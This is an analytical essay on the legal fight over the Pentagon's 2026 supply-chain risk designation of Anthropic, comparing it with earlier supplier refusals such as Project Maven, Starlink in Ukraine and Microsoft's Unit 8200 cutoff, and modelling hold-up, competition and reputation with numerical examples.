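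In her judgment of August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by imposing the penalties before telling Anthropic the reasons and hearing its reply. The department's main fear, that Anthropic could disable a model during an operation, rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could have corrected.

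The designation also failed under the statute. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier arguing openly for a contract term. The law also requires the defense secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. In his letters to congressional committees, Hegseth said only that there were none.

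Another procedural failure involved the state's dual role as customer and enforcer. Department regulations require the under secretary responsible for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He was therefore supplying the grounds for a penalty against the company that refused the concession he wanted. Michael said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization, but Lin found no change to the regulations that would have allowed this.

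Lin also found that the designation was arbitrary and that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. She ruled against most of the agencies that had ended their use of Claude on Trump's order, but not against those that had taken no final action. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by giving the order, because it had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority.

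### The ruling under § 4713

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called that order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On June 3 the department reviewed the designation and kept it, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. Anthropic challenged that decision too, and the court combined the two cases.

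On September 25 the court ruled for the government, two to one. Judge Katsas's opinion relies partly on the wording of § 4713, which Congress passed in 2018. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt how it works. This is broader than § 3252, which refers to an adversary. Katsas found that the department had ample support for seeing such a risk in Claude, given the restrictions Anthropic builds into it and the recent dispute over its use in a military operation.

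The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows delayed notice when national security is urgently at stake. The majority found that prompt notice, followed by a fair opportunity to respond, was enough.

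| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason for the government's action | Public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Came too late | Came soon enough |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already criticized Hegseth's decision sharply at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government.

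The two rulings concern different statutes, but their explanations of the government's motive are hard to reconcile. Part of the disagreement arises because Lin judged a broader set of actions, including a government-wide ban and a commercial boycott that have little to do with any contract term, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the department's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The rest comes from how far each court trusted the department's account of its reasons. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

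On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier cases and with Lin's judgment.

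The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few requests for full-court review.

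### Declining to buy and punishing a refusal

A military has to be free to reject a product whose limits it cannot accept, and neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed this. In the numerical example, if the state cancels and pays the developer's costs, the developer is no worse off than if it had never signed. The developer can then keep its limit, and the military can spend its money elsewhere. A developer gives up the limit or stays away because it fears penalties that reach beyond the contract.

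Lin similarly distinguished the government's power as a contractor from its power as a sovereign. Ending a contract or awarding it to someone else is a contractor's decision, and courts review such decisions more leniently. She treated the 2026 measures as sovereign acts because they barred Anthropic from all federal work, tried to cut it off from private customers, and made a public example of it. The government's lawyer conceded that the more lenient standard does not apply to actions beyond keeping or ending a contract.

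Even an ordinary cancellation can be unlawful if its purpose is to punish speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a trash hauler who had criticized the Kansas county he worked for. The government can still win if it shows that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its needs as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. When Lin asked at the July hearing whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

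The § 4713 designation is harder to classify than the boycott. It keeps a supplier out of one customer's systems, which resembles a decision not to buy. But it also labels the company a security risk and blocks it from working as a subcontractor. After the May hearing, Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the department had a milder option, which was to wind down its use of Claude through ordinary procurement. The department instead chose a law that the government has rarely used.

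The government argues that an ordinary cancellation would not have been enough. Claude reached the department through other companies' products, so ending Anthropic's own agreement could have left the model inside software that the military still depended on. An order covering the whole supply chain applies to those products too. Anthropic began selling to the department years after Congress passed § 4713, so it accepted the business knowing that this power existed. On this view, the state used a power that was always part of the bargain because its supplier would not accept a term that soldiers needed. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that courts should review such decisions but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the department's needs.

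This is a serious answer to the charge of rewriting the contract, and its strongest point is the one about subcontractors. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned subcontractors and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to exclude them. But those rules generally apply to companies the government has suspended or barred, so they might not have covered a supplier that had only refused a contract term. The department could also have required each prime contractor to replace Claude, which would have taken more work but would not have labeled Anthropic a threat.

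The government's two reasons also call for different remedies. If the problem was Anthropic's refusal of an essential term, an agreement on March 4 would have solved it, which explains why Michael was still negotiating. A mild penalty, or none, would have been enough once the department had found another supplier. If the problem was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model, a new contract would not have solved it, and it is hard to see why Michael wanted one. The department could have had both concerns, and an agreement could have restored enough trust to make the risk of tampering tolerable. But Michael does not say this in his memo, and his email two days later suggests he cared mainly about the term.

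The CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The concern is reasonable because most AI developers build restrictions into their models, and many disagree with customers about what a contract allows. Unless the full court changes the decision, a developer that insists on a limit has to plan for losing both the contract it is negotiating and its place in the whole defense supply chain.

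## Earlier refusals and withdrawals by military suppliers

According to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, no American company had received a supply-chain risk designation before Anthropic. But several had already withheld work or services from a military. Google left a Pentagon project after a staff protest in 2018, SpaceX limited its satellite internet service in Ukraine in 2022, and Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. In 2019, Microsoft had refused its staff's request to abandon a US Army contract.

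If the hold-up account is right, the harm from a refusal should depend on what each side had invested and could not recover, when the refusal came, how much notice the military had, and what fallback was available. The consequences for the supplier also matter, because a developer deciding whether to insist on a limit will look at how customers treated earlier companies that did.

### Google and Project Maven

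The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts get through the footage from its 1,100 drones. The software labeled vehicles, buildings and other objects. It helped the people who selected targets and ordered strikes but did neither itself, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Google joined in September 2017 on an 18-month contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia firm. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, had wanted Google more than any other supplier, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, who discusses her history of the project in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026).

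Neither side had sunk much into Maven by the time trouble began. The project cost about $70 million in 2017 and was far from complete. Google told its staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although The Intercept (2018) found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The expected revenue gave Google a reason to stay, but it was not a specific investment, because Google could give it up without losing money already spent.

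News reports revealed Google's military contract in March 2018. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against it and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost. Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff in April she was sorry the company had signed the contract before writing any ethical guidelines.

On June 1 Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract but would keep working until it expired in March 2019. The petition had asked Google to cancel it. By letting it expire instead, Google fulfilled the contract, gave the protesters most of what they wanted, and left the Pentagon about nine months to find another supplier.

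Google also helped with the handover. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google therefore stopped supplying image recognition for Maven but kept renting out computers for it. Employees who objected to drone warfare may have seen little difference, but the arrangement left the Pentagon with less to rebuild.

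More than a dozen large defense firms offered to replace Google, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor turned to Palantir, which had no part in Maven at the start. Palantir built a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System over about six months, in competition with other companies. Toh and Mullins write that Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a computer-vision company, also took on Maven work after Google left.

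Notice is valuable because replacing a supplier takes time. Suppose the 100 and the 30 in the numerical example are values for a full year, so that each month on the fallback costs the military 70/12, or about 5.8. If a replacement as good as the original takes T months to build, and the supplier gives N months' notice, the military loses

70 × (T − N)/12,

or nothing if N is at least as large as T. When T is 6, a refusal without notice costs 35, three months' notice halves the loss, and nine months' notice eliminates it. The formula leaves out the cost of the new integration work. It also flatters the Maven handover a little, because Palantir's six months produced a pilot and not a finished system.

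The military also did not yet depend on Maven, so a supplier's departure would do little immediate harm. Manson writes that the project sent its first algorithms to a base in Somalia, where analysts soon stopped using them because the labels flickered on and off distractingly.

Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said that if the best engineers refused to help, the Pentagon would pay "somebody who is far less capable" to build a worse product, whose mistakes could later endanger troops. Nobody can test this properly without knowing what Google would have built. The military did find a replacement, the Maven Smart System, and wanted more of it. By Dubach's figures, the contract grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. Outsiders have little other evidence. According to a Lawfare review of Manson's book, Maven's budget is classified and reporters have been unable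 to obtain its records for years.

The Pentagon was angry at first. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, criticized companies that worked in China but would not work for the US military. But an internal memo of June 28, 2018, warned that the department had to win the "hearts and minds" of the people it needed, and the department responded to the refusal by looking for ways to bind itself. It created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which began with humanitarian projects, and asked an advisory board that included Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt to propose ethical principles. Joshua Marcuse, who managed the board's review, said that AI experts "have to choose to work with us" and that the department should offer them a commitment they could verify.

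Google does not seem to have suffered any lasting penalty, since it won a share of the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract.

Less than a week after the Maven announcement, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. The principles still allowed military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care. Google dropped this pledge in February 2025, when it deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. In 2026 the company signed an agreement for classified military work. Employees protested again but appeared to have much less leverage than in 2018, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

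Google had kept to the pledge mainly because breaking it risked another staff revolt. Manson thinks companies have since reduced some of that opposition by letting employees who dislike government work move to other departments. A military could find the reversal reassuring, because it means a supplier's objection may fade. It could equally conclude that a supplier's policy at signing is a poor guide to its policy seven years later.

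### Microsoft and the Army headset

In November 2018 Microsoft won a contract worth up to about $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headset, which overlays digital images on the wearer's view, for soldiers in combat. The following February a group of employees asked the company to cancel the contract, saying they had not agreed to build weapons. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused. He said Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedoms.

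The protest therefore did the Army no harm, and in 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion. But soldiers who tested the headset complained of headaches and nausea, and the program fell behind. In 2025 Microsoft handed it over to Anduril, a defense company. The Army thus lost its lead supplier for technical and commercial reasons. A military that prepares to replace a supplier protects itself against such failures as well as against a supplier's moral objections.

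### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2022 Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, began storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agency had concluded that its own computers could not hold the calls of an entire population, according to the press investigation summarized in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). The collection grew to as much as 8,000 terabytes, held in a data center in the Netherlands, according to a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

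The unit had sunk years of work into a system that ran on Azure, and Microsoft had probably sunk much less. Microsoft says it dealt with Israel's defense ministry as an ordinary commercial customer on standard terms, although the Guardian reported that the company worked with the unit to plan its move to Azure. Those terms prohibited the mass surveillance of civilians, as Microsoft (2025) stated when it announced a formal review on August 15, 2025, so the company was enforcing a limit it had already published.

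The Guardian and two partner publications broke the story on August 6, seven weeks before Microsoft announced that it had disabled the services. Microsoft told Israeli officials in the second half of September that the unit had violated its terms, and made the announcement about a week later, on September 25. By then the unit appears to have already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

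Israeli military officials said afterwards that the cutoff had not damaged operations. They had a motive to say so even if it was false, since admitting damage would show other suppliers how much power they have. But Ynetnews' *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* cited accounts that the unit had withdrawn its data beforehand, and stored recordings are easier to move than software that staff use all day. It is less clear how well the unit replaced the AI services it lost at the same time.

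Microsoft disabled only certain subscriptions. Its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry also kept other cloud services, office software and translation tools, and had an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms. This resembles the arrangement in the numerical example that lets the developer decline the contested use but not halt everything else.

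The cutoff may have done little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded, because the surveillance could continue if the recordings went to Amazon. Amazon told the Guardian that it has no "visibility into" what customers run on its cloud, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft was similarly limited because it does not open its customers' files in such an investigation. It searched its own business records instead, and Smith thanked the Guardian for finding sources with information the company could not get. Microsoft might never have enforced its ban if those sources had not talked to reporters.

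Microsoft had earlier tried approving uses one at a time. In the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others. The company regards this help as a careful and limited exception to its normal terms. It has not published how long each decision took, which a commander would most want to know.

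Microsoft has probably lost business because of the refusal. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported estimates that Israeli defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry was likely to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year. Part of this shift would have happened anyway, because Microsoft lost Nimbus, Israel's main government cloud tender, to those two companies in 2021. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) gives both that loss and the Unit 8200 affair as reasons for Microsoft's poor standing in Israel.

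Globes also reports a belief that Amazon and Google accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel their Israeli contracts unilaterally. If so, Israel's defense units responded to a refusal by giving more work to suppliers that had largely given up their ability to refuse. Berger thinks that security agencies could avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if such cutoffs become common. The Israel Democracy Institute called the episode "a warning shot" and worried that an American company might suspend image-analysis services during a military crisis.

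Microsoft has since begun to strengthen the human rights reviews it conducts before signing national security contracts. A refusal at that stage would do a military very little harm. But such a review might not have caught the Unit 8200 problem if the unit's plans were vague at signing or if local managers kept them from headquarters. Globes reports that Microsoft suspected its Israeli managers of not being fully open about how the ministry was using its systems, and that the head of the Israeli office left after an internal investigation.

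### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX started sending terminals for its Starlink satellite internet service to Ukraine soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink for a large part of their battlefield communications and for flying drones. The Ukrainian government valued SpaceX's contributions at more than $100 million, in a statement reported by Fortune (2023). But SpaceX was providing the terminals for free and had no military contract, so it could restrict the service at any time without breaking a promise.

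In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to use Starlink in an attack on Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson then clarified his account, and CNN and The Washington Post corrected their reports, according to Snopes (2023). Mind.ua's *Musk refused to turn on Starlink satellite Internet in Crimea* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report that also describes a refusal to switch the service on, which forced Ukraine to change its plan.

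In theory, a supplier that declines to extend coverage leaves the customer no worse off, unlike one that turns off coverage the customer relied on. But if the officers planning the attack thought the coverage was already there, the practical effect is the same, because a naval drone that loses its connection is useless either way. What those officers knew about the boundary, and when, remains in dispute.

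The allegation about Kherson is more serious because, if true, it means SpaceX switched off a working service during a battle without notice. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut during Ukraine's counteroffensive there (carried by Insurance Journal, 2025). Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon but learned almost nothing about the cause. According to USAfrica (2025), one source dated the outage to September 30, 2022, and people familiar with the order thought Musk feared a Russian nuclear response. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that the outage had stalled an attempt to encircle Russian troops, although Ukraine retook the area within weeks. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

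Musk's behavior over money fits the theory better than his refusal to cover Crimea, which came from fear of nuclear war. There is no sign that he offered to cover Crimea for a fee. In October 2022, when Ukraine could hardly do without Starlink, he publicly called on the Pentagon to take over the funding, then backed down. SpaceX and Ukraine had never agreed on a long-term price, as in the version of the numerical example in which the price stays open until the integration is finished. SpaceX had donated so much equipment and service that it could fairly ask for payment, but Ukraine was in a poor position to look for another supplier.

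SpaceX added a limit the following February. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to restrict its use for controlling drones. A Ukrainian military official called her remarks "strange", given how openly the army had been using Starlink in combat. Restricting a service after a year of tolerated use does more harm than restricting it from the start, because by then the army has trained its crews and designed its drones around it.

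The Pentagon dealt with the problem by signing a contract in June 2023 to buy Starlink service for Ukraine, reportedly including 400 to 500 terminals whose coverage area the Pentagon would control. It kept the price and terms secret. That September, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that future contracts should say more explicitly that the military might use a product in war (Fortune, 2023). For those terminals, at least, the residual control right moved from the supplier to the side that would suffer most from an interruption, which is consistent with Grossman and Hart's reasoning.

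The dispute ended with the Pentagon paying for a service that SpaceX had been giving away. The Pentagon could hardly have punished SpaceX instead because, as the NZ Herald noted, it depended on the company for far more than Starlink in Ukraine.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What each side had sunk | When the refusal came | Notice | Fallback | Reported harm to the military | Supplier afterwards |
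|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Little on either side; the project was immature | At the end of the contract | About nine months | Many willing firms; Palantir built a pilot in about six months | Delay and lost expertise, hard to measure | Won a share of a large cloud contract in 2022; returned to classified work in 2026 |
| Microsoft, Army headset, 2019 | A new development contract | No refusal, despite the staff's demand | None needed | None needed | None from the protest | Won a far larger contract, then handed the program to Anduril in 2025 |
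| SpaceX, Crimea, 2022 | Ukraine relied on the service; SpaceX had donated much of it | Before or during an operation | Disputed | No equal | Ukraine changed its plan | Won a Pentagon contract in 2023 |
| SpaceX, Kherson, 2022 (SpaceX disputes this) | The same | During a battle | None | No equal | Lost communications; a stalled encirclement | The same |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | The unit had built a large system on Azure; Microsoft had probably sunk less | In the middle of a contract | About a week from Microsoft, seven weeks from the press | Amazon's cloud | None, according to Israeli officials | Lost some defense business, partly for other reasons |

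The table cannot establish that refusals at renewal do less damage than refusals during operations, because the two cases that suggest this also differ in how much the military depended on the supplier. Google's departure at renewal caused the Pentagon frustration and extra work, while the Kherson outage, if Reuters described it correctly, left an army without communications under fire. But Google, the only company in the table that refused at renewal, was leaving a project that analysts barely used. If it had walked out overnight in June 2018, the immediate damage might still have been small.

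Unit 8200 is the most useful case for separating them. Microsoft acted in the middle of a contract, against a unit at war that had relied on its cloud for years, but the reported harm was slight. The unit had seven weeks' warning and could move its data to a rival supplier. A refusal at renewal may be safer mainly because a contract's end date usually gives a military the same warning and chance to switch. If so, refusing to renew a contract that expires next week, with no replacement ready, would leave a military nearly as exposed as a sudden cutoff would.

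The breadth of the refusal also seems to matter. Microsoft disabled one set of services and kept the others running. Losing Starlink around Kherson would have stopped everything the troops there used it for, though nobody at SpaceX is known to have objected to most of those uses. This matches the numerical example, in which the power to halt all service harms the military more than the ban on the contested use, although one disputed outage is weak support.

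None of the suppliers that refused suffered anything like the penalties of 2026, for several possible reasons. Google left the project, so the Pentagon did not have to keep using a product while arguing about its limits, as it did with Anthropic. The Pentagon needed SpaceX too much to threaten it. Israel had much less power over an American company than the US government has, and could only take its business elsewhere. The harsher treatment in 2026 may also have had more to do with who was running the Pentagon than with these differences, and there are too few cases to rule that out.

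These cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. The public learned of them from protesting employees, leaked documents and a celebrity biography. A company that quietly declines to bid, or that settles its limits in a contract and never argues about them, gets no press coverage. Most AI firms may not want to refuse. In Bowne's surveys and interviews, business decision-makers at AI firms generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, though engineers might have answered differently.

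Selective press coverage can make refusals seem more harmful than they are. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that suppliers refuse a military 100 times and 10 of those refusals do serious harm. If the press reports 8 of the 10 harmful refusals but only 9 of the 90 harmless ones, 47 percent of the refusals the public hears about (8 of 17) did serious harm, although the true rate is 10 percent. Secrecy has the opposite effect, since a military that loses a service during a classified operation has good reason to tell nobody.

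## How competition and repeated contracts change the incentives

A second supplier is the obvious protection against hold-up, because one supplier's refusal does less harm when the military can turn to another. But a second supplier also makes it harder for a developer to keep a right to refuse, because the military can take its business to a company that sets no limits.

Suppose a rival in the numerical example offers an equally good model at the same price of 15 and permits unrestricted use. The military nets 50 from the rival and 45 from the developer that bars the contested use. To win the contract, the developer must either offer a model worth at least 5 more in ordinary work or cut its price to 10, which would only cover its adaptation cost and leave it no gain.

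The rival may dislike the contested use too. If it would lose L from that use, it needs a price of at least 10 + 0.1L, which leaves the military with 55 − 0.1L. The developer with the limit can offer the military up to 50, so it can beat the rival only if L is more than 50. The limits survive competition if every developer objects strongly, but a single capable developer that objects only mildly can offer the military a better deal than the others.

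The rival offers the best protection if the military has already integrated the rival's model. After a halt, the military then pays the rival 15 to continue, so it loses 15 instead of 70. With an even split, the most the developer could charge for ending the halt falls from 35 to 7.5. But preparing the rival's model costs another 40, and in peacetime the military might as well wait until it needs the model. During an operation, when a halt costs 300, a ready replacement saves 285, so preparation is worthwhile if the chance of a halt is above 40/285, or about 14 percent. If the software made it easy to swap models and the second integration cost only 10, that threshold would fall to 3.5 percent.

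A military with two models can also give the contested work to the one whose developer allows it. The other developer's limit then keeps that company out of the work but does not stop the work from being done. This may satisfy a developer that mainly wants to avoid taking part, but it does little for one that worries about the people under surveillance.

### The fighter engine competition

In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney made the only engine for the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engine was powerful but wore out quickly, and it sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. According to Camm's RAND study, *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, Pratt responded to complaints by pointing out that the engine met the Air Force's specifications, and offered to help fix the problems only if the Air Force paid in full. Camm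 notes that a sole supplier can use any surprise to reopen an agreement on better terms.

General Electric (GE), which had lost the recent competitions for fighter engines, built a demonstration engine with its own money in 1975. The Air Force began funding its development in 1979, partly to put pressure on Pratt. Pratt tried to get Congress to cut the funding, but this strengthened the Air Force's support for GE. Because GE adapted an existing bomber engine, development cost the Air Force about $330 million, compared with the $1.5 billion it would have expected to spend on an entirely new design.

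In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE, about three-quarters of the year's total, and the rest from Pratt. *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984), by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that this split cost more than buying every engine from either company. The Air Force justified the extra cost by citing future savings, more responsive contractors and protection against production interruptions. According to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025), Pratt had quoted a much higher price for anything less than the whole order. The Air Force gave it a share anyway to preserve competition.

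The competition ran annually until 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Pratt recovered and won the larger share for fiscal 1990, with 138 engines to GE's 93 (Los Angeles Times, *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*).

In *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony for GAO, Sullivan (2007) put the savings over the first four years at nearly 30 percent of the cost of buying the engines and about 21 percent of their lifetime cost. These figures compare actual costs with the program's baseline estimate, so they depend on how good that estimate was. Both companies had also designed engines that needed much less maintenance, so better engineering explains some of the savings, although Pratt might not have offered the improvements without a competitor.

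The case for a second F-35 engine was less clear. Sullivan estimated that the engine would cost an extra $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and that competition would recover this if it saved 10 to 12 percent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It’s Still a Question of Short-term Economics*, the Institute for Defense Analyses, working for the Pentagon, thought competition would need to save about 18 percent and did not expect it to. But the institute agreed with the Pentagon's own analysts that competition would probably make the contractors more responsive. Congress ended the funding in 2011.

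Second sourcing should be easier for AI models than for engines in one respect. When the Air Force splits an engine order, each manufacturer makes fewer engines and takes longer to learn how to make them cheaply. AI developers train their models for civilian customers anyway, so the military mainly pays to integrate a second model.

The Air Force pressured Pratt by cutting its share of the order, which Pratt could win back the next year. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic altogether, leaving its remaining suppliers with one fewer capable competitor. Reducing a supplier's share is gentler than excluding it, but still threatens refusal rights. Pratt was bargaining over money, and the Air Force could have cut its share just as easily over a principled limit on use.

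### Suppliers' records and the detail of contracts

A buyer that expects a supplier to exploit gaps in a contract can try to leave fewer gaps. This takes time and money, and a detailed contract can commit both sides to terms that no longer make sense when the work begins. *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* (Crocker and Reynolds, 1993) studies this tradeoff in the pricing terms of Air Force engine contracts. It concludes that the parties chose how much to leave open in a way that kept the overall cost of contracting down.

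In *Relational Contract*, the doctoral thesis that preceded their article, Reynolds (1989) examined how a supplier's reputation related to the price terms of 44 engine purchases under 13 contracts between 1970 and 1987. He rated the price terms on a nine-step scale, from prices largely left to be settled later to prices fixed at the start. He measured reputation by counting the legal cases that had involved the supplier, its parent and its sister companies over about five years. Air Force contracting officers had told him that they judged suppliers partly by whether they settled disputes through negotiation or litigation.

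Suppliers with more cases got tighter price terms. In Reynolds's basic estimate, ten additional cases were associated with a shift of about five steps toward a fixed price. The shift fell to about three steps when he accounted for a general trend over time, but remained statistically significant. Terms were looser when delivery was further away and, in most of his estimates, when the engine was having more technical problems.

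The data come from only two suppliers, and the count of lawsuits is a crude measure of opportunism because it includes cases the companies won and suits by private citizens that had nothing to do with engines. Reynolds also found tighter terms after the second supplier arrived in 1984, but this result reversed when he added the time trend. His study therefore cannot separate the effect of competition from other changes over the same years.

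The logic should apply to a buyer's record too. A developer that has seen the state override another company's limits has reason to ask for more detailed terms. But AI's future uses are hard to specify, which makes such terms difficult to write.

### When the military keeps its word

A good record is worth protecting only if the military expects to need it again. Suppose the military signs a series of contracts like the one in the numerical example, each requiring new integration, and the contested use comes up during one of them. It gains 50 now by overriding the limit. If developers then refuse to deal with it, it loses 15 on each later contract, because its fallback nets 30 instead of 45.

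Let δ be the military's discount factor, meaning the value it places today on receiving 1 from the next contract. It keeps its word if

15δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 50,

which requires δ to be at least 50/65, or about 0.77. If better rival models raise its fallback to 42, it loses only 3 on each later contract and the figure becomes 50/53, or about 0.94. A military with good alternatives has less reason to protect its reputation with any one developer.

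Developers might also keep selling but charge for the risk. A developer that expects the military to ignore the limit breaks even at a price of 30. The military then nets 35 on each later contract, which is a milder punishment than losing access.

| After the military overrides the limit | Its net return on each later contract | Discount factor needed to keep its word |
|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse to sell; fallback of 30 | 30 | 0.77 |
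| Developers sell at 30 and assume unrestricted use | 35 | 0.83 |
| Developers refuse to sell; fallback of 42 | 42 | 0.94 |
| An equal rival sells unrestricted use at 15 | 50 | No discount factor is high enough |

Anthropic's 2025 agreement was for two years. If contracts came that far apart and the military discounted future gains at 3 percent a year, its discount factor δ would be about 0.94. That is enough to protect the limit when the military's fallback is 30, and borderline when it is 42. But an official who has a 70 percent chance of still being in office for the next contract, and who cares only about results while in office, has a δ of about 0.66. North and Weingast made a similar point about kings who needed money immediately. The incentive to respect the limit is weaker still in an emergency. If the contested use is worth 500, even a military with a fallback of 30 needs a δ of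 0.97.

Developers must also be willing to punish a broken promise for a long time. Even a military that values future contracts as highly as the present one will override the limit if it expects developers to return after three contracts, because it would gain 50 and lose only 45. Courts can partly offset this weakness. If a court made the military pay the developer's adaptation cost of 10, the gain from overriding the limit would fall to 40 and the first figure in the table to 0.73.

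Repeated contracts restrain the developer as well. A developer that halts service to extract 35 risks losing 5 on every later contract, so it will keep providing service only if its discount factor is at least 35/40, or about 0.88. If the military has a rival's model ready, the developer can extract only 7.5, and the required discount factor falls to 0.6. Competition can therefore make the developer's promise of continuous service more believable, while making the military's promise to respect a limit less believable. But if competition removes nearly all of the developer's future profits, the developer has little to lose by halting service.

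### Other suppliers' response to the designation

If suppliers treat the designation of Anthropic as a broken promise, some will probably avoid Pentagon contracts, charge more or insist on stronger terms. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, argues that technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, told the court in October that its ruling "will threaten all defense contractors".

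The associations represent companies with a direct interest in limiting the government's power, and their brief names no company that has stopped bidding or raised its price. It is more specific about the burden on contractors, who had to look for every use of Claude in their defense work, including code it had helped to write. Some would need at least six months to replace Claude. The department gave itself 180 days, but the brief says contractors had to start complying within days or weeks.

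Contractors could draw a different lesson from these costs than the associations do. A contractor that has just paid to remove Claude may decide that the safest AI supplier is one that never argues with the Pentagon. Soon after the designation, Duffy noted in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that several defense contractors were already moving to other AI providers. Boeing, Lockheed and other large suppliers had said almost nothing in public. Duffy considers their silence acquiescence, but they may have been afraid to object or have been working privately for a settlement.

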